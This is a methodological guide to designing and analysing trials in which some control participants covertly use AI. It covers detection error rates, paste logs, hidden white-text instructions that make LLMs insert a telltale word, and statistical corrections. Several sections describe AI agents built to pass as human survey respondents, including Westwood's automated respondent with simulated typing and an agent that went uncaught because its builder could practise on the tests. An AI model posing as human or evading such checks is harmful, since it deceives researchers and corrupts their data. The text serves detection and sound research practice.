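Suppose researchers are testing whether an AI assistant improves the letters people write in a 20-minute online task. They recruit participants on Prolific, and graders score the letters. The researchers should pay a flat $5, with no bonus for quality. The instructions should tell both groups that they may use only the tools on the study page, and the control group's version should name ChatGPT and similar services as forbidden. They should also explain why the rule matters, say that dictionaries and spellcheckers are allowed, and ask participants to promise to follow it. Showing the instructions as images isn't worth the trouble. With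 participants' consent, the page should record keystrokes and pasting, but it shouldn't block either.

The planning range for a monitored online task is 5–15% contamination, so the trial should recruit 1.4 times as many participants as it would need without contamination. Supervised single sessions, with contamination of 5% or less, would need about 1.1 times as many. Supervision therefore saves money only if a supervised participant costs less than about 1.25 times as much as an online one, which is unlikely. Reducing bias is a better reason to supervise. If a 15% underestimate could change a decision that depends on the trial, the researchers should supervise participants in person, even if that means recruiting fewer of them.

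In an eight-week trial of whether a chatbot helps novices learn a laboratory procedure, each participant attends dozens of sessions. A promise on the first day not to use AI isn't enough for a trial this long, so staff should regularly repeat the rule and the reason for it. Participants should work on study-owned laptops with AI sites and AI search summaries blocked, and leave their phones in lockers. The phone rule should apply to both groups so that it doesn't cause dropouts in only one. The researchers should describe all these conditions before randomization, when a refusal doesn't unbalance the comparison. The two groups should also attend at different times.

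Researchers should pay participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial rather than for succeeding at the procedure. Some participants will then try less hard, but a large prize for success would give them a reason to consult a chatbot in the evenings.

The main weakness is the evenings, because the researchers can't block AI use in participants' homes. They can make AI less useful there by keeping protocols and notes on site and revealing each task only when the session starts. These restrictions make the trial less realistic, since a novice working alone could plan overnight, and the trial may understate how much the chatbot helps with that planning. If overnight planning is central to the question, the researchers should allow it and accept more contamination. Either way, they should plan for 15% contamination and measure how much occurs.

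## Detecting covert AI use

Researchers who plan for 15% contamination in a trial still have to find out whether the actual rate was 5% or 30%. They can look for signs of covert AI use in participants' typing, writing, screens and network traffic, and in what participants admit afterwards. Most of these methods can help estimate how many people in a group used AI, but few can show that a particular person did.

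Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detection method works. Sensitivity is the share of AI users the method flags, and specificity is the share of other participants it leaves unflagged. A method with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity misses 40% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

### From the flagged share to the true share

The flagged share includes some innocent people and leaves out some AI users. If p is the true share of AI users, then

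flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the method above flags 12% of a control group, the estimated rate of covert AI use is 0.07 / 0.55, or about 13%. In a group of 1,000, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
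| Used AI | 76 | 51 | 127 |
| Did not use AI | 44 | 829 | 873 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The method makes 95 mistakes, but the 51 misses and 44 false positives nearly cancel, so even the uncorrected 12% is close to the true rate. The mistakes therefore do little harm to a researcher who only needs c for the dilution formula. They matter more when judging individuals, because 44 of the 120 people flagged, a little over a third, did not use AI. A researcher who refuses to pay everyone flagged would wrongly withhold payment from those 44.

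The rarer AI use is, the larger the share of flagged people who didn't use AI. At a rate of 1%, which Sehgal and colleagues found across all submissions to Prolific, the same method would flag about 56 people in 1,000, and about 50 of them would not have used AI.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If specificity were 98% instead of 95%, the same 12% would imply that 17% of people used AI. At 90%, it would imply only 4%. A pilot that wrongly flags none of 50 people is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of 7%, so researchers should test specificity on a few hundred people. Sampling error adds uncertainty even if researchers know both error rates exactly. If a method flags 24 of 200 people, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 5% to 21%. When a method flags fewer people than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number, and the best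 estimate is zero.

Requiring two methods to flag the same person reduces false accusations. If the errors of two methods with these error rates were independent, both would flag 46 of the AI users in the table and only two of the people who didn't use AI. In practice the errors often coincide. Someone who drafts their own answers in a word processor and pastes in the polished text may set off both a paste log and a text classifier.

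Researchers can measure a method's specificity by testing it on people they have supervised, or on answers written before ChatGPT was released. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because people who use AI on request behave differently from people who hide their use. Xu and Malkin randomly assigned the 88 students in their pilot to use an LLM or not, hoping to train detectors on the results. Some students pasted in answers several paragraphs long without shortening them, which made their AI use easy to spot. A method tested on such participants will look more sensitive to covert use than it is.

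### Typing, pasting and leaving the page

A script on the study page can record every keystroke, copy, paste, and tab switch. Xu and Malkin recorded all of these in their 2025 survey about drones and privacy, along with the text participants copied or pasted. Of the 199 people who were free to paste, 30.7% copied or pasted something at least once, so a single paste is weak evidence of AI use.

After reading the responses and logs by hand, Xu and Malkin settled on two rules. One flags people who copy at least ten words of the survey and paste at least ten words from elsewhere. The other flags people who paste at least once for every open-ended question, which also catches those who give the chatbot a screenshot. Pasted text sometimes reveals its source. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label that appears when a user selects text in ChatGPT, and deleted those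 words before submitting.

The rules can wrongly flag people who write their answers in another program, although the instructions can ask them not to. The rules also miss people who retype AI output. Xu and Malkin combined the people the rules flagged with everyone who admitted using AI, for a total of 46 suspects. They had no independent evidence of who had used AI, and they devised the rules from the same responses, so nobody knows the rules' error rates.

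The list still provides a rough standard for judging weaker signals, such as whether a participant left the page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This signal classified 79.9% of participants correctly, but flagging nobody would have classified 77% correctly. The published scores imply that it flagged 24 of the 46 suspects and 18 of the other 153 people, for a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 88%. If 10% of a control group used AI, two thirds of the people flagged would not have used it. They may have left the page to answer a message or look up a word.

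Mouse clicks did not distinguish the suspected AI users from the other participants. The suspects were expected to be faster, but their median time was 607 seconds, against 372 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In the crowdwork experiment of 2023, by contrast, workers who admitted using an LLM were faster. Unusual reaction times are no better as evidence of bots, as Chetverikov (2026) argues in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*. The researchers who had relied on them have conceded the point.

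A simpler form of log is a snapshot of the draft, which the page saves every few seconds. A paragraph that appears whole between two snapshots can't have been typed. The Argentine trial used this method to look for AI use among its controls. Snapshots can wrongly implicate people who dictate or paste in their own notes, and like paste logs, they miss AI text that a participant retypes.

### Clues in the answers

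Researchers train text classifiers on examples of human and AI writing, then use them to score new answers by which kind they resemble more. Classifiers need a fair amount of text, but the median human answer to one of Xu and Malkin's open-ended questions was 12 words long. Classifiers also can't detect AI help that doesn't show in the wording, such as an idea. The detectors that Zhang, Katoh and Pei compared disagreed widely about the same answers. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests that Pangram, a commercial detector, does better than its competitors. Researchers should still measure its false alarm rate on their own task, since this can vary a lot between surveys.

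Human readers make mistakes too. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which readers recognized AI-generated texts only about 40% of the time. The two raters in Xu and Malkin's study did better. Judging by the published counts, they recognized about seven in ten of the suspects on the list and wrongly suspected about 4% of the others. However, most of the people they wrongly suspected were on Prolific, where only five participants were on the list. Close to half of the people they suspected on Prolific, if not more, may therefore have been innocent.

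Xu and Malkin also asked two odd questions to see whether chatbots would answer them differently from people. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153. People more often chose a relative, a friend or a performer. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of the suspects answered in more than one word, compared with 6% of the others.

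These differences may have as much to do with the platform as with AI. Forty-one of the 46 suspects came from MTurk, and all but eight of the other participants came from Prolific. The suspects also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, which 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right, so many of the suspects had probably used AI for the open-ended questions and clicked through the rest. Researchers should test the dinner question within a single platform before relying on it.

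Similarity between answers is another clue. Answers from participants suspected of using AI were longer than other participants' answers, covered more themes and resembled one another more closely. Researchers can put the study's questions to several chatbots in advance and look for close matches, but how closely an answer matches depends on how the participant phrased the request. Near-identical answers may also come from one person with several accounts. Occasionally, an answer is clearly a chatbot's, such as one that Rilla and colleagues received: "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do."

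### Hidden instructions and the LLM pollution case study

Researchers can hide an instruction for LLMs to include an odd word in their answers, for example by putting it on the page in white letters on a white background. This works when a participant copies the whole page into a chatbot, or when an agent reads the page's code. It fails if the participant photographs the screen, or if the model detects the instruction and ignores it. Hardly anyone would write the odd word by chance, but a blind participant's screen reader may read the instruction aloud, and the participant may follow it.

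The case study by Rilla and colleagues combined a hidden instruction with other checks. After a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on one page, they added four measures to the main study, which had roughly 1,000 participants:

- 0.2% failed to get past a tick-box test for bots.
- 2.7% scored below 0.7 on an invisible test that rates how human a visitor's behaviour looks.
- 1.6% (16 people) included the word "hazelnut", which only the hidden text had mentioned.
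- 4.7% tried to copy or paste, which the page blocked.

Only two of the 16 people who wrote "hazelnut" also had a low score on the invisible test. A team that used only one of these measures could have reported a rate anywhere from 0.2% to 4.7%, and whom it accused would have depended largely on the measure it chose. The bot tests check for automation, whereas the hidden word shows that someone passed the page's text to a model, and a paste attempt may have nothing to do with AI. Rilla and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, not as an estimate of prevalence.

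In the 2023 crowdwork experiment, three methods gave different estimates of LLM use among workers who were neither asked to avoid LLMs nor hindered from using them. The estimate was 27.6% from a classifier, 15.8% from workers' own admissions, and 10.9% from a strict count of suspicious behaviour. Such differences are expected because admissions miss workers who lie, the strict count misses careful users, and the classifier wrongly flags some workers who didn't use an LLM. Researchers can compare shares from different methods only after correcting each share for the errors of its method.

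### Westwood's automated respondent

Attention checks were designed to catch inattention and misunderstanding, not LLMs. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent to find out how completely these checks fail.

One part of his program reads each survey page, including transcripts of any video, and enters the answers. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini model, generates the answers. It receives a prompt of about 500 words that assigns it an age, education, income and home state, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. The program pauses as if to read and types one key at a time, with plausible typos and corrections.

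Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never answered that it had visited the moon or been elected president. In one question, the instructions were for humans to type 17 and LLMs to type the first digits of pi. The program always typed 17, as did seven of nine other models. Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an LLM and hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN. The program declined 97.7% of them, but it named 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

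Rothschild and colleagues reply that Westwood fails to distinguish between three problems: people who get help from an LLM, agents that a person sends to a single survey, and agents that operate on a recruitment platform without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated only the second. To remain on a platform such as Prolific, an agent would also need a verified identity and a credible history across many studies. They add that he withheld his code, so nobody else can check the central results. Both objections limit what the study shows about how common agents are, but they don't make attention checks reliable, because an ordinary participant with a chatbot can also pass them.

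The most thorough later study is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). It gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people supervised in person, several kinds of AI agent, and participants from seven online sources. More than 16% of the supervised people failed some of the tests, and without this human comparison their failures would have been mistaken for AI use. Five tests worked well: an analysis of typing, a multipart reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions and Google's invisible bot test. Attention checks and a direct question about AI use were not among them.

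| Who took the survey | Flagged by typing alone | Flagged by any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People supervised in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents working alone | 100% | 100% |
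| ChatGPT Atlas with a person's help | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The tests also caught every run by six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the survey. A seventh expert knew the tests and could practise on them, and the resulting agent was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 fee. Researchers should therefore vary their tests and keep them secret. (The expert did not try to evade Google's test, to avoid violating web browsers' terms and conditions.)

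If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the correction formula lowers Prolific's rate from 6.0% to about 3.7% and MTurk's from 41% to about 40%. Prolific's rate does not differ significantly from that of the supervised people, so its true share of agents could be zero. Even the corrected figures may be too high, because unsupervised people sometimes paste text or look up answers, which the same tests can flag. Such overcounting may partly explain why Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues detected agents in at most 1% of responses outside MTurk.

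Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may not catch people who use an LLM to improve their own answers. Those people are a larger problem than agents for most trials, and a low rate of detected agents is only weak evidence that they are rare.

A physical task can also show that a person is present. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), Chinese-speaking participants on Prolific had to handwrite a line of poetry and submit a picture of it. One picture looked AI-generated, and SynthID, Google's tool for recognizing its own models' output, confirmed that it was. A participant who passes this check may still ask a chatbot for the answers.

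### Screen recordings and network logs

A screen recording shows what the participant did, and often whether it was deliberate. Reviewers who see a chatbot on the screen will rarely accuse someone wrongly if the rules are clear about autocomplete and AI search summaries. But reviewing is slow. The 54 recordings of AI-free tasks that METR's researchers labelled in their first developer trial would total roughly 100 hours at the average task length. A random sample of recordings is enough to estimate the rate of covert AI use. Recordings miss AI use on phones, and they deter or catch only people who keep the recorder running.

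Researchers can log which sites each machine contacts if participants use study-owned laptops or a laboratory network. Encryption hides what the participant typed, so the log shows a visit to a chatbot but not the question. Researchers may wrongly suspect a participant whose text editor contacted an AI service in the background. They also can't use the log to tell AI search summaries from ordinary search results when both come from the same address. Neither recordings nor network logs have well-established error rates, so a trial that relies on either should test it during the pilot by having staff break the rules on purpose.

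### Confession under amnesty

An amnesty question asks participants whether they used AI, with a promise that they won't be penalized for their answer. It can uncover use that logs don't capture, such as a question to a chatbot at home. Xu and Malkin told survey participants that the answer would not affect their payment, yet all five suspected AI users on Prolific denied using it. On MTurk, 19 of 49 people said yes, and the pasting rules had already flagged 17 of those 19.

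A line of reassurance in the survey is evidently not enough, because participants may doubt it or fear for their standing on the platform. It should help to pay them first and promise that admitting AI use won't affect their access to future studies, as a 2024 survey of Prolific users did. The question should ask both groups how often they used AI for specific actions, such as looking something up, correcting wording or generating an answer. An anonymous form may produce more honest answers, but researchers then learn only the rate of AI use and can't link it to scores.

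Confessions give a minimum rate of covert AI use. Researchers can also test their other detection methods on people who confess, though these people may have tried less hard to hide their AI use.

Asking the same question also identifies some agents. Commercial agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed for Xu and Malkin. An agent told to pose as human, like Westwood's, will usually deny using AI.

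### When the answer comes from a second device

When a participant reads a chatbot's answer from a phone and types it into the study page, there is no paste or tab switch to detect, and a screen recording doesn't show the chatbot. This is the main gap in keystroke studies such as the 2025 study on Prolific. The table shows which traces remain.

| Method | Whom it may wrongly accuse | What survives retyping |
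|---|---|---|
| Keystroke and paste log | People who dictate or draft elsewhere | Typing rhythm, but not pasting |
| Leaving the page | Anyone who checks a message | Nothing |
| Repeated snapshots | People who dictate or paste their own notes | A draft that grows without revision, if snapshots are frequent |
| Text classifier or reader | Polished or formulaic writers | Most of the signal, unless the participant rewords the answer |
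| Hidden instruction | People who use screen readers | Nothing, if the chatbot saw only a photograph |
| Screen recording | Very few people | Nothing |
| Network log | People whose software contacts AI by itself | Nothing, unless the phone uses the study's network |
| Amnesty question | Careless respondents | Everything, if the participant is honest |

Typing rhythm is the most interesting of the remaining signals. People who compose as they type tend to stop, delete and go back, while someone copying from a phone is more likely to type steadily from beginning to end. Xu and Malkin suggest counting backspaces and comparing rhythms, but they found nothing suspicious in their own timing data. Zhang and colleagues' typing analysis flags an unusually even rhythm, but they validated it against agents, not people copying from a phone, so it is unknown how well it detects retyping. Typing analysis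 can't be used on multiple-choice answers, and an answer of a dozen words contains too little typing to judge.

A supervisor who can see participants' hands is the practical way to detect second devices in a trial. Researchers can also ask participants to explain their answers aloud without notes. A poor explanation is grounds for suspicion, but participants who did their own work may also explain it poorly if they are nervous.

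### Fairness, privacy and pay

Some honest participants are more likely than others to be falsely accused of using AI. A participant who writes in their first language and translates the result may paste in a fluent block of text. Logs and classifiers can flag this as AI use even if every idea is the participant's own. Researchers who allow translation should provide a tool for it on the study page, so that honest users don't look like cheats. Researchers can also mistake broken English for a sign of AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who traced apparent bots to people in other countries who knew little or no English and were filling in surveys for money. Calling these people AI was a mistake, even though they were not honest participants. Before using a detector, researchers should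 measure its false-alarm rate separately for native and non-native writers.

Logs can collect far more than a study needs. Pasted text may include a password or a private message, and a screen recording may show other people's names. WU Vienna advises storing only patterns of input, such as whether text was typed or pasted. That protects participants, but it loses clues in the text itself, such as the phrase "Ask ChatGPT". As a compromise, the page can check pasted text against the survey's own wording and a list of telltale phrases, then save only the result and the text's length. Researchers should state in the consent form what they record, as Xu and Malkin did.

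Refusing to pay participants can also exclude them from later studies. Xu and Malkin admitted only workers with approval rates above 98%, so two wrongful rejections would disqualify someone with 100 submissions. Rilla and colleagues add that detection should not alienate or exclude genuine participants. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, regardless of any suspicions. That is the sensible rule for a trial that detects covert use only by statistical signals, because paying a few cheats costs little and participants who won't lose pay for admitting AI use are more likely to answer an amnesty question truthfully. If researchers do intend to refuse payment, they should announce the rule in advance, require direct evidence such as a recording of the chatbot on the screen, and let the participant respond before deciding.

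## Analysing and reporting a trial when some controls used AI

When researchers know roughly how many of their controls used AI, how they should analyse the results depends on the question they want to answer. If the hospital wants to know what would happen if it bought the chatbot for doctors who can already open ChatGPT on their phones, it can use the unadjusted results. If it wants to know how much better doctors do with the chatbot than with no AI at all, it has to remove the effect of the covert use. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* gives an example of the second question for a new drug. Health economists want to compare the drug with a world in which nobody can get it, so they need to factor out any controls who took it.

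Morgan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials*, recommend deciding what to estimate before choosing a statistical method. If participants depart from their assigned treatment in ways that would not occur in the setting the trial represents, they recommend estimating what the results would have been without those departures. Covert AI use is such a departure when the control group represents a time before modern chatbots, because nobody could have used one then.

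### What each analysis estimates

An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as assigned and relies on little more than sound randomization and complete results. It estimates the effect of giving participants access to AI. When some controls use AI, it estimates that effect relative to a control group in which some people found their own AI tools.

A per-protocol analysis leaves out the people who broke the rules and compares the rest. It estimates the effect of AI only if those left in the two groups are still alike, apart from differences the researchers measured and adjusted for.

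The complier average effect is the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in uptake between the groups. In the hospital's trial, it is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 points. Economists call it the local average treatment effect, a term from Imbens and Angrist (1994). It applies to people whose use of AI depends on the group they are in, so it leaves out anyone who would use AI whichever group they were in.

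*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier average effect as a check on it. This order is sensible because only the complier average effect depends on how well the researchers detect AI use.

### Why dropping covert users breaks the randomization

Removing the controls who cheated can bias the comparison, because randomization made the two full groups alike and the controls who obeyed are only part of one of them. The researchers can't trim the treatment group to match, since nobody knows which of its doctors would have cheated as controls.

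Suppose that half of the hospital's doctors would score 55 without AI and the other half 70, which gives the same average of 62.5 as before. AI adds 7.5 points for everyone, and 20 of the 100 controls use it covertly. The table shows the hospital's results if all 20 came from the weaker half and if all 20 came from the stronger half. The as-treated analysis in the third row moves the covert users into the AI group instead of dropping them.

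| Analysis | Weaker doctors cheat | Stronger doctors cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Per-protocol | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| As-treated | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| Complier average effect | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the weaker doctors cheat and the hospital drops them, the remaining controls average 64.4 instead of 62.5, and the hospital understates the uplift by even more than if it had left the cheats in. If the stronger doctors cheat, the remaining controls are too weak and the hospital overstates the uplift. Dropping the covert users gives the right answer only if they are typical of the group. *Statistical Methods for Adjusting Estimates of Treatment Effectiveness for Patient Nonadherence* reaches the same conclusion about medical trials, and describes as-treated comparisons as also prone to selection bias.

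Exclusions can reverse a trial's conclusion. Morgan and colleagues reanalysed TOPPS, which tested whether doctors could give platelet transfusions to patients with blood cancers only when they showed signs of bleeding, instead of routinely when their platelet count was low. The investigators would accept the new policy if it increased the share of patients with a significant bleed by no more than 15 percentage points. With everyone included, the increase was 8.4 points and the upper confidence limit was 15.2, so the policy narrowly failed. Without the patients whose doctors had departed from the assigned policy, the increase was 4.5 points with an upper limit of 12.0, and the policy passed. The likely reason is that, among patients who bled, the exclusions removed a much higher proportion from the new-policy group than from the routine group.

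Dropping controls flagged for AI use creates an additional problem in AI trials, because the people flagged may not be the ones who cheated. Many detection methods look for long or polished answers, so they flag people partly for doing well. Researchers may drop an honest control who pastes in a good letter and keep someone who cheated by copying two sentences from a phone. This removes good work from the control group and exaggerates the benefit of AI.

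Inverse probability weighting can correct some of the error. If 20 of the 50 weaker controls cheated, the hospital can drop them and count each of the remaining 30 as 50/30, or 1.67, doctors. The controls then average 62.5 again, and the estimate is 7.5. This method requires the researchers to have measured everything that affects both cheating and performance. It fails if every weaker doctor cheated, because none remain to be weighted. A short test of unaided skill before randomization makes weighting far more credible.

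### What the complier average effect assumes

Hesser (2020), in *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, sorts participants into four types. Compliers use the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. Always-takers use it in either group, and in an AI trial they include the covert users. Never-takers don't use it in either group. Defiers use it if and only if they are assigned to the control group.

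Randomization puts about the same share of each type in both groups. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives an example in *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*. Ten of 100 controls take the treatment, so about 10% of participants are always-takers. Ten of 100 treated participants refuse it, so about 10% are never-takers. If there are no defiers, the other 80% are compliers. An intention-to-treat effect of 40 then implies an effect of 40 / 0.8 = 50 among compliers.

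The division is valid only under certain conditions:

- There are no defiers. In an AI trial, a participant could become one by ignoring a clumsy study chatbot when assigned to it and opening ChatGPT when assigned to do without.
- Assignment affects results only through AI use. This fails if knowing that they lack AI makes controls work harder or give up.
- The treatment is the same thing for everyone who takes it. Covert users who have a better or worse AI than the treatment group break this condition.
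- One participant's assignment doesn't affect another's results, so there is no spillover.

Dividing by the gap in uptake also magnifies any error in the intention-to-treat effect. If extra effort adds a point to the hospital's control average, the intention-to-treat effect falls from 6 to 5, and the complier average effect falls from 7.5 to 6.25.

Researchers can partly test the second condition by looking at people who were given access to AI but never used it. If assignment works only through use, it should not affect these people's outcomes. In a field experiment with Alibaba's customer-service agents, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), researchers found no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes of agents who never used their AI assistant. This test can miss a modest effect if few people ignore the tool.

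Hesser's example shows how far the three estimates can diverge. In a 309-participant trial of an online treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, only 55% of the treatment group opened the module that the trial was designed to test, and controls had no access to it. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.42 standard deviations (SD). Dropping the treatment-group participants who never opened the module raised the estimate to 0.58 SD, and the complier average effect was 0.76 SD. But the standard error of the complier average effect was twice that of the intention-to-treat effect, so the evidence that the treatment worked at all was no stronger. Researchers therefore can't use the correction to get a clear result from a trial that contamination has left inconclusive.

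Analysts also have to decide what counts as use. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which people negotiated in groups of three. Between 28% and 38% of the participants who were offered AI never used it for a proposal. The adjustment for this counts anyone who used AI for at least one proposal as a user, whether they consulted it once or relied on it throughout, so it estimates the effect of typical use, not constant use. Analysts who adjust only for uptake in the treatment group are also assuming that no controls used AI. If 65% of treated participants use AI and 10% of controls do so covertly, dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by 0.65 instead of 0.55 gives an estimate that is 15% too low.

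### The Argentine trial

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports enough about uptake to do the whole calculation. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 replied to an email from a fictional boss. They had to diagnose a business problem from a short report and propose a solution. The treatment group had an AI assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers compared 520 less educated participants, who had completed less than half of a postsecondary degree, if any, with 654 who had completed more. The top prize was worth about 15 hours' work at the minimum wage, which was a strong temptation to cheat in an experiment designed to take 20 minutes.

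The researchers told participants, at the start and again just before the task, not to consult outside sources. The platform recorded when participants left the page and reminded them that this was against the rules. During the task, 31% of controls and 19% of treated participants left the page. The researchers then searched the controls' drafts, which the platform had saved every minute, for further evidence. In 6% of controls, they found direct signs of AI use, such as emojis, bullet points or fragments of a chatbot conversation.

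They also measured the largest jump in each draft's length between consecutive snapshots. Among treated participants, the median was 198 words for those who used the assistant and 28 for those who did not. The researchers flagged the 12% of controls who had left the page and whose draft had jumped by more than 75 words. Using both kinds of evidence, they flagged 13% of controls (11% of the less educated and 15% of the more educated).

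The page log provides a rough check on that figure. If both groups left the page equally often for innocent reasons, the extra 12 percentage points among controls would be people looking for help. That is close to 13%, although neither figure covers people who used a phone without leaving the page.

The next table shows the effects of access divided by the gaps in uptake, with the gaps calculated first using the detected rate of covert use and then using twice that rate.

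| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat effect | 1.242 SD | 0.834 SD |
| Treated participants who used the assistant | 81% | 86% |
| Controls detected using AI | 11% | 15% |
| Complier average effect at the detected rate | 1.242 / 0.70 = 1.77 SD | 0.834 / 0.71 = 1.17 SD |
| Complier average effect at twice the detected rate | 1.242 / 0.59 = 2.1 SD | 0.834 / 0.56 = 1.5 SD |

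Doubling the rate is plausible. The researchers set the 75-word threshold at the 25th percentile of jumps among treated AI users, so a quarter of those users would have fallen below it. If covert users pasted text in the same way, and a third of them worked from a phone, the rule would have caught only about half of them (0.75 × 0.67). But some flagged controls may have pasted in their own drafts. If no controls had used AI, the estimates would be 1.53 and 0.97.

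Doubling the rate adds about 0.3 SD to each estimate, more than the margin of sampling error. The main uncertainty about the effect of AI use in this trial therefore comes from the detection method, and recruiting more participants would not have reduced it.

The trial's central finding, that AI helps less educated participants more, is more robust because it holds in every version of the calculation. AI's effects on the two education groups would be equal only if about 39% of the more educated controls had used AI, over two and a half times the detected rate, and there had been no undetected use among the less educated.

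Covert users probably did not have an equivalent AI. The researchers had loaded the report into the assistant in advance and given treated participants a short tutorial. Covert users had to copy the report into a chatbot, including a figure and a table, and may have left something out. But they could choose a newer model than GPT-4.1. If their AI helped half as much as the assistant, the assistant's effects on its users would be about 1.65 and 1.06 SD at the detected rates of covert use. If it helped one and a half times as much, they would be about 1.93 and 1.31 SD. These figures assume that the assistant helped everyone within an education group equally.

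Treated participants may also have used outside AI. The trial counts them as AI users only if they messaged the assistant, but almost a fifth of treated participants left the page. If some of those who didn't message the assistant used their own chatbot, the true gap in uptake is wider than 0.70 and the effect of AI use is smaller than the estimate in the table.

Covert AI use also inflates the unit in which the trial expresses all scores, the standard deviation of the less educated controls, because it spreads their scores out. If AI use was unrelated to ability and added 1.77 SD to the scores of 11% of the group, it would account for about 30% of the variance. The standard deviation without AI would then be about 0.83 of the measured one, and every effect would be a fifth larger in the corrected unit. Researchers can avoid the problem by also reporting effects in points on the original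 scale.

The researchers present the effect of access as their main result and note that, because some controls used AI, it is a conservative estimate of the effect compared with no AI. Access is the right main result for a study of what happens when people are offered a chatbot. The effect of using one is better given as a range, perhaps 1.5 to 2.1 SD for less educated participants and 1.0 to 1.5 SD for more educated ones.

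### Worst-case bounds

If researchers know which controls used AI, they can put bounds on the treatment effect without assuming anything about how good the covert AI was. They don't know how these controls would have done without it, so they calculate worst-case bounds by replacing these controls' results first with the lowest possible values and then with the highest. *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* (2017) reports bounds for a trial of eye surgery alongside the intention-to-treat and per-protocol estimates.

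Bounds work best for success-or-failure outcomes. In the Argentine trial, 49.5% of less educated controls identified the root cause of the business problem, compared with 84.1% of less educated treated participants. If all of the 11% flagged as AI users succeeded only because of AI, the control success rate without AI would be 38.5%, and access to the assistant would have raised it by 45.6 percentage points. If AI made no difference to any of them, access raised the rate by 34.6 points. For more educated participants, the range is 23.4 to 38.4 points.

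These ranges assume that AI never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without that assumption, all the flagged controls could have failed with AI when they would have succeeded without it, and the lower ends of the ranges would fall to 23.6 and 8.4 points. The assistant would still have helped both groups. Researchers who know how the flagged controls did can narrow the ranges, but undetected AI users would widen them.

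On a scale with many possible scores, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. If the hospital graded letters from 0 to 100 and its 20 covert users came from the weaker half, the worst-case range would run from −1.5 to 18.5 points. Assuming AI never lowers a score narrows the range to 6 to 18.5 points. For outcomes with no upper limit, such as time taken, there may be no worst case.

### When nobody measured covert use

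Many trials have no reliable figure for AI use among controls, but the researchers can still show how their conclusion depends on it. Suppose a trial measured an effect of 6 points and its logs show that 80% of treated participants used the AI. The table gives the effect of using the AI for different assumed rates of use among controls.

| Controls who used AI | Their AI helped half as much | It helped equally | It helped half as much again |
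|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 30% | 9.2 | 12.0 | 17.1 |

Each entry is 6 / (0.8 − c × r), where c is the share of controls who used AI and r is how much their AI helped relative to the study's AI. The researchers should make the same table for the upper and lower confidence limits. Before they see the results, they should choose the range of c from studies with similar participants and tasks.

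The table is most useful when a decision depends on whether the effect reaches a particular value. If the AI is worth its price only when its effect is 10 points or more, buying it is justified only if at least 20% of controls used an equally good AI. That would be unlikely in a single supervised session but quite possible in an unmonitored online writing task. Readers who disagree with the researchers about contamination can use a different row.

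### What a report should state

Medical researchers often fail to report contamination. Of the 234 articles on mental-health trials in *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, only 23 measured how many controls had received the treatment. The share ranged from 5% to 33% across the middle half of those trials, so readers can't safely assume a typical value for the others.

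*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) does much better. The treatment was to give up AI assistants, and the control group gave them up for only one day. A browser extension recorded messages to ChatGPT during the period without AI, and participants also reported any use of assistants. Of those who completed the final survey, 214 of 263 in the treatment group (81%) and 217 of 237 in the control group (92%) followed the rule throughout. The trial also reports that 14% of the treatment group and 26% of the control group never completed that survey, so readers can see that the compliance figures leave out a fifth of the participants, and more from the control group.

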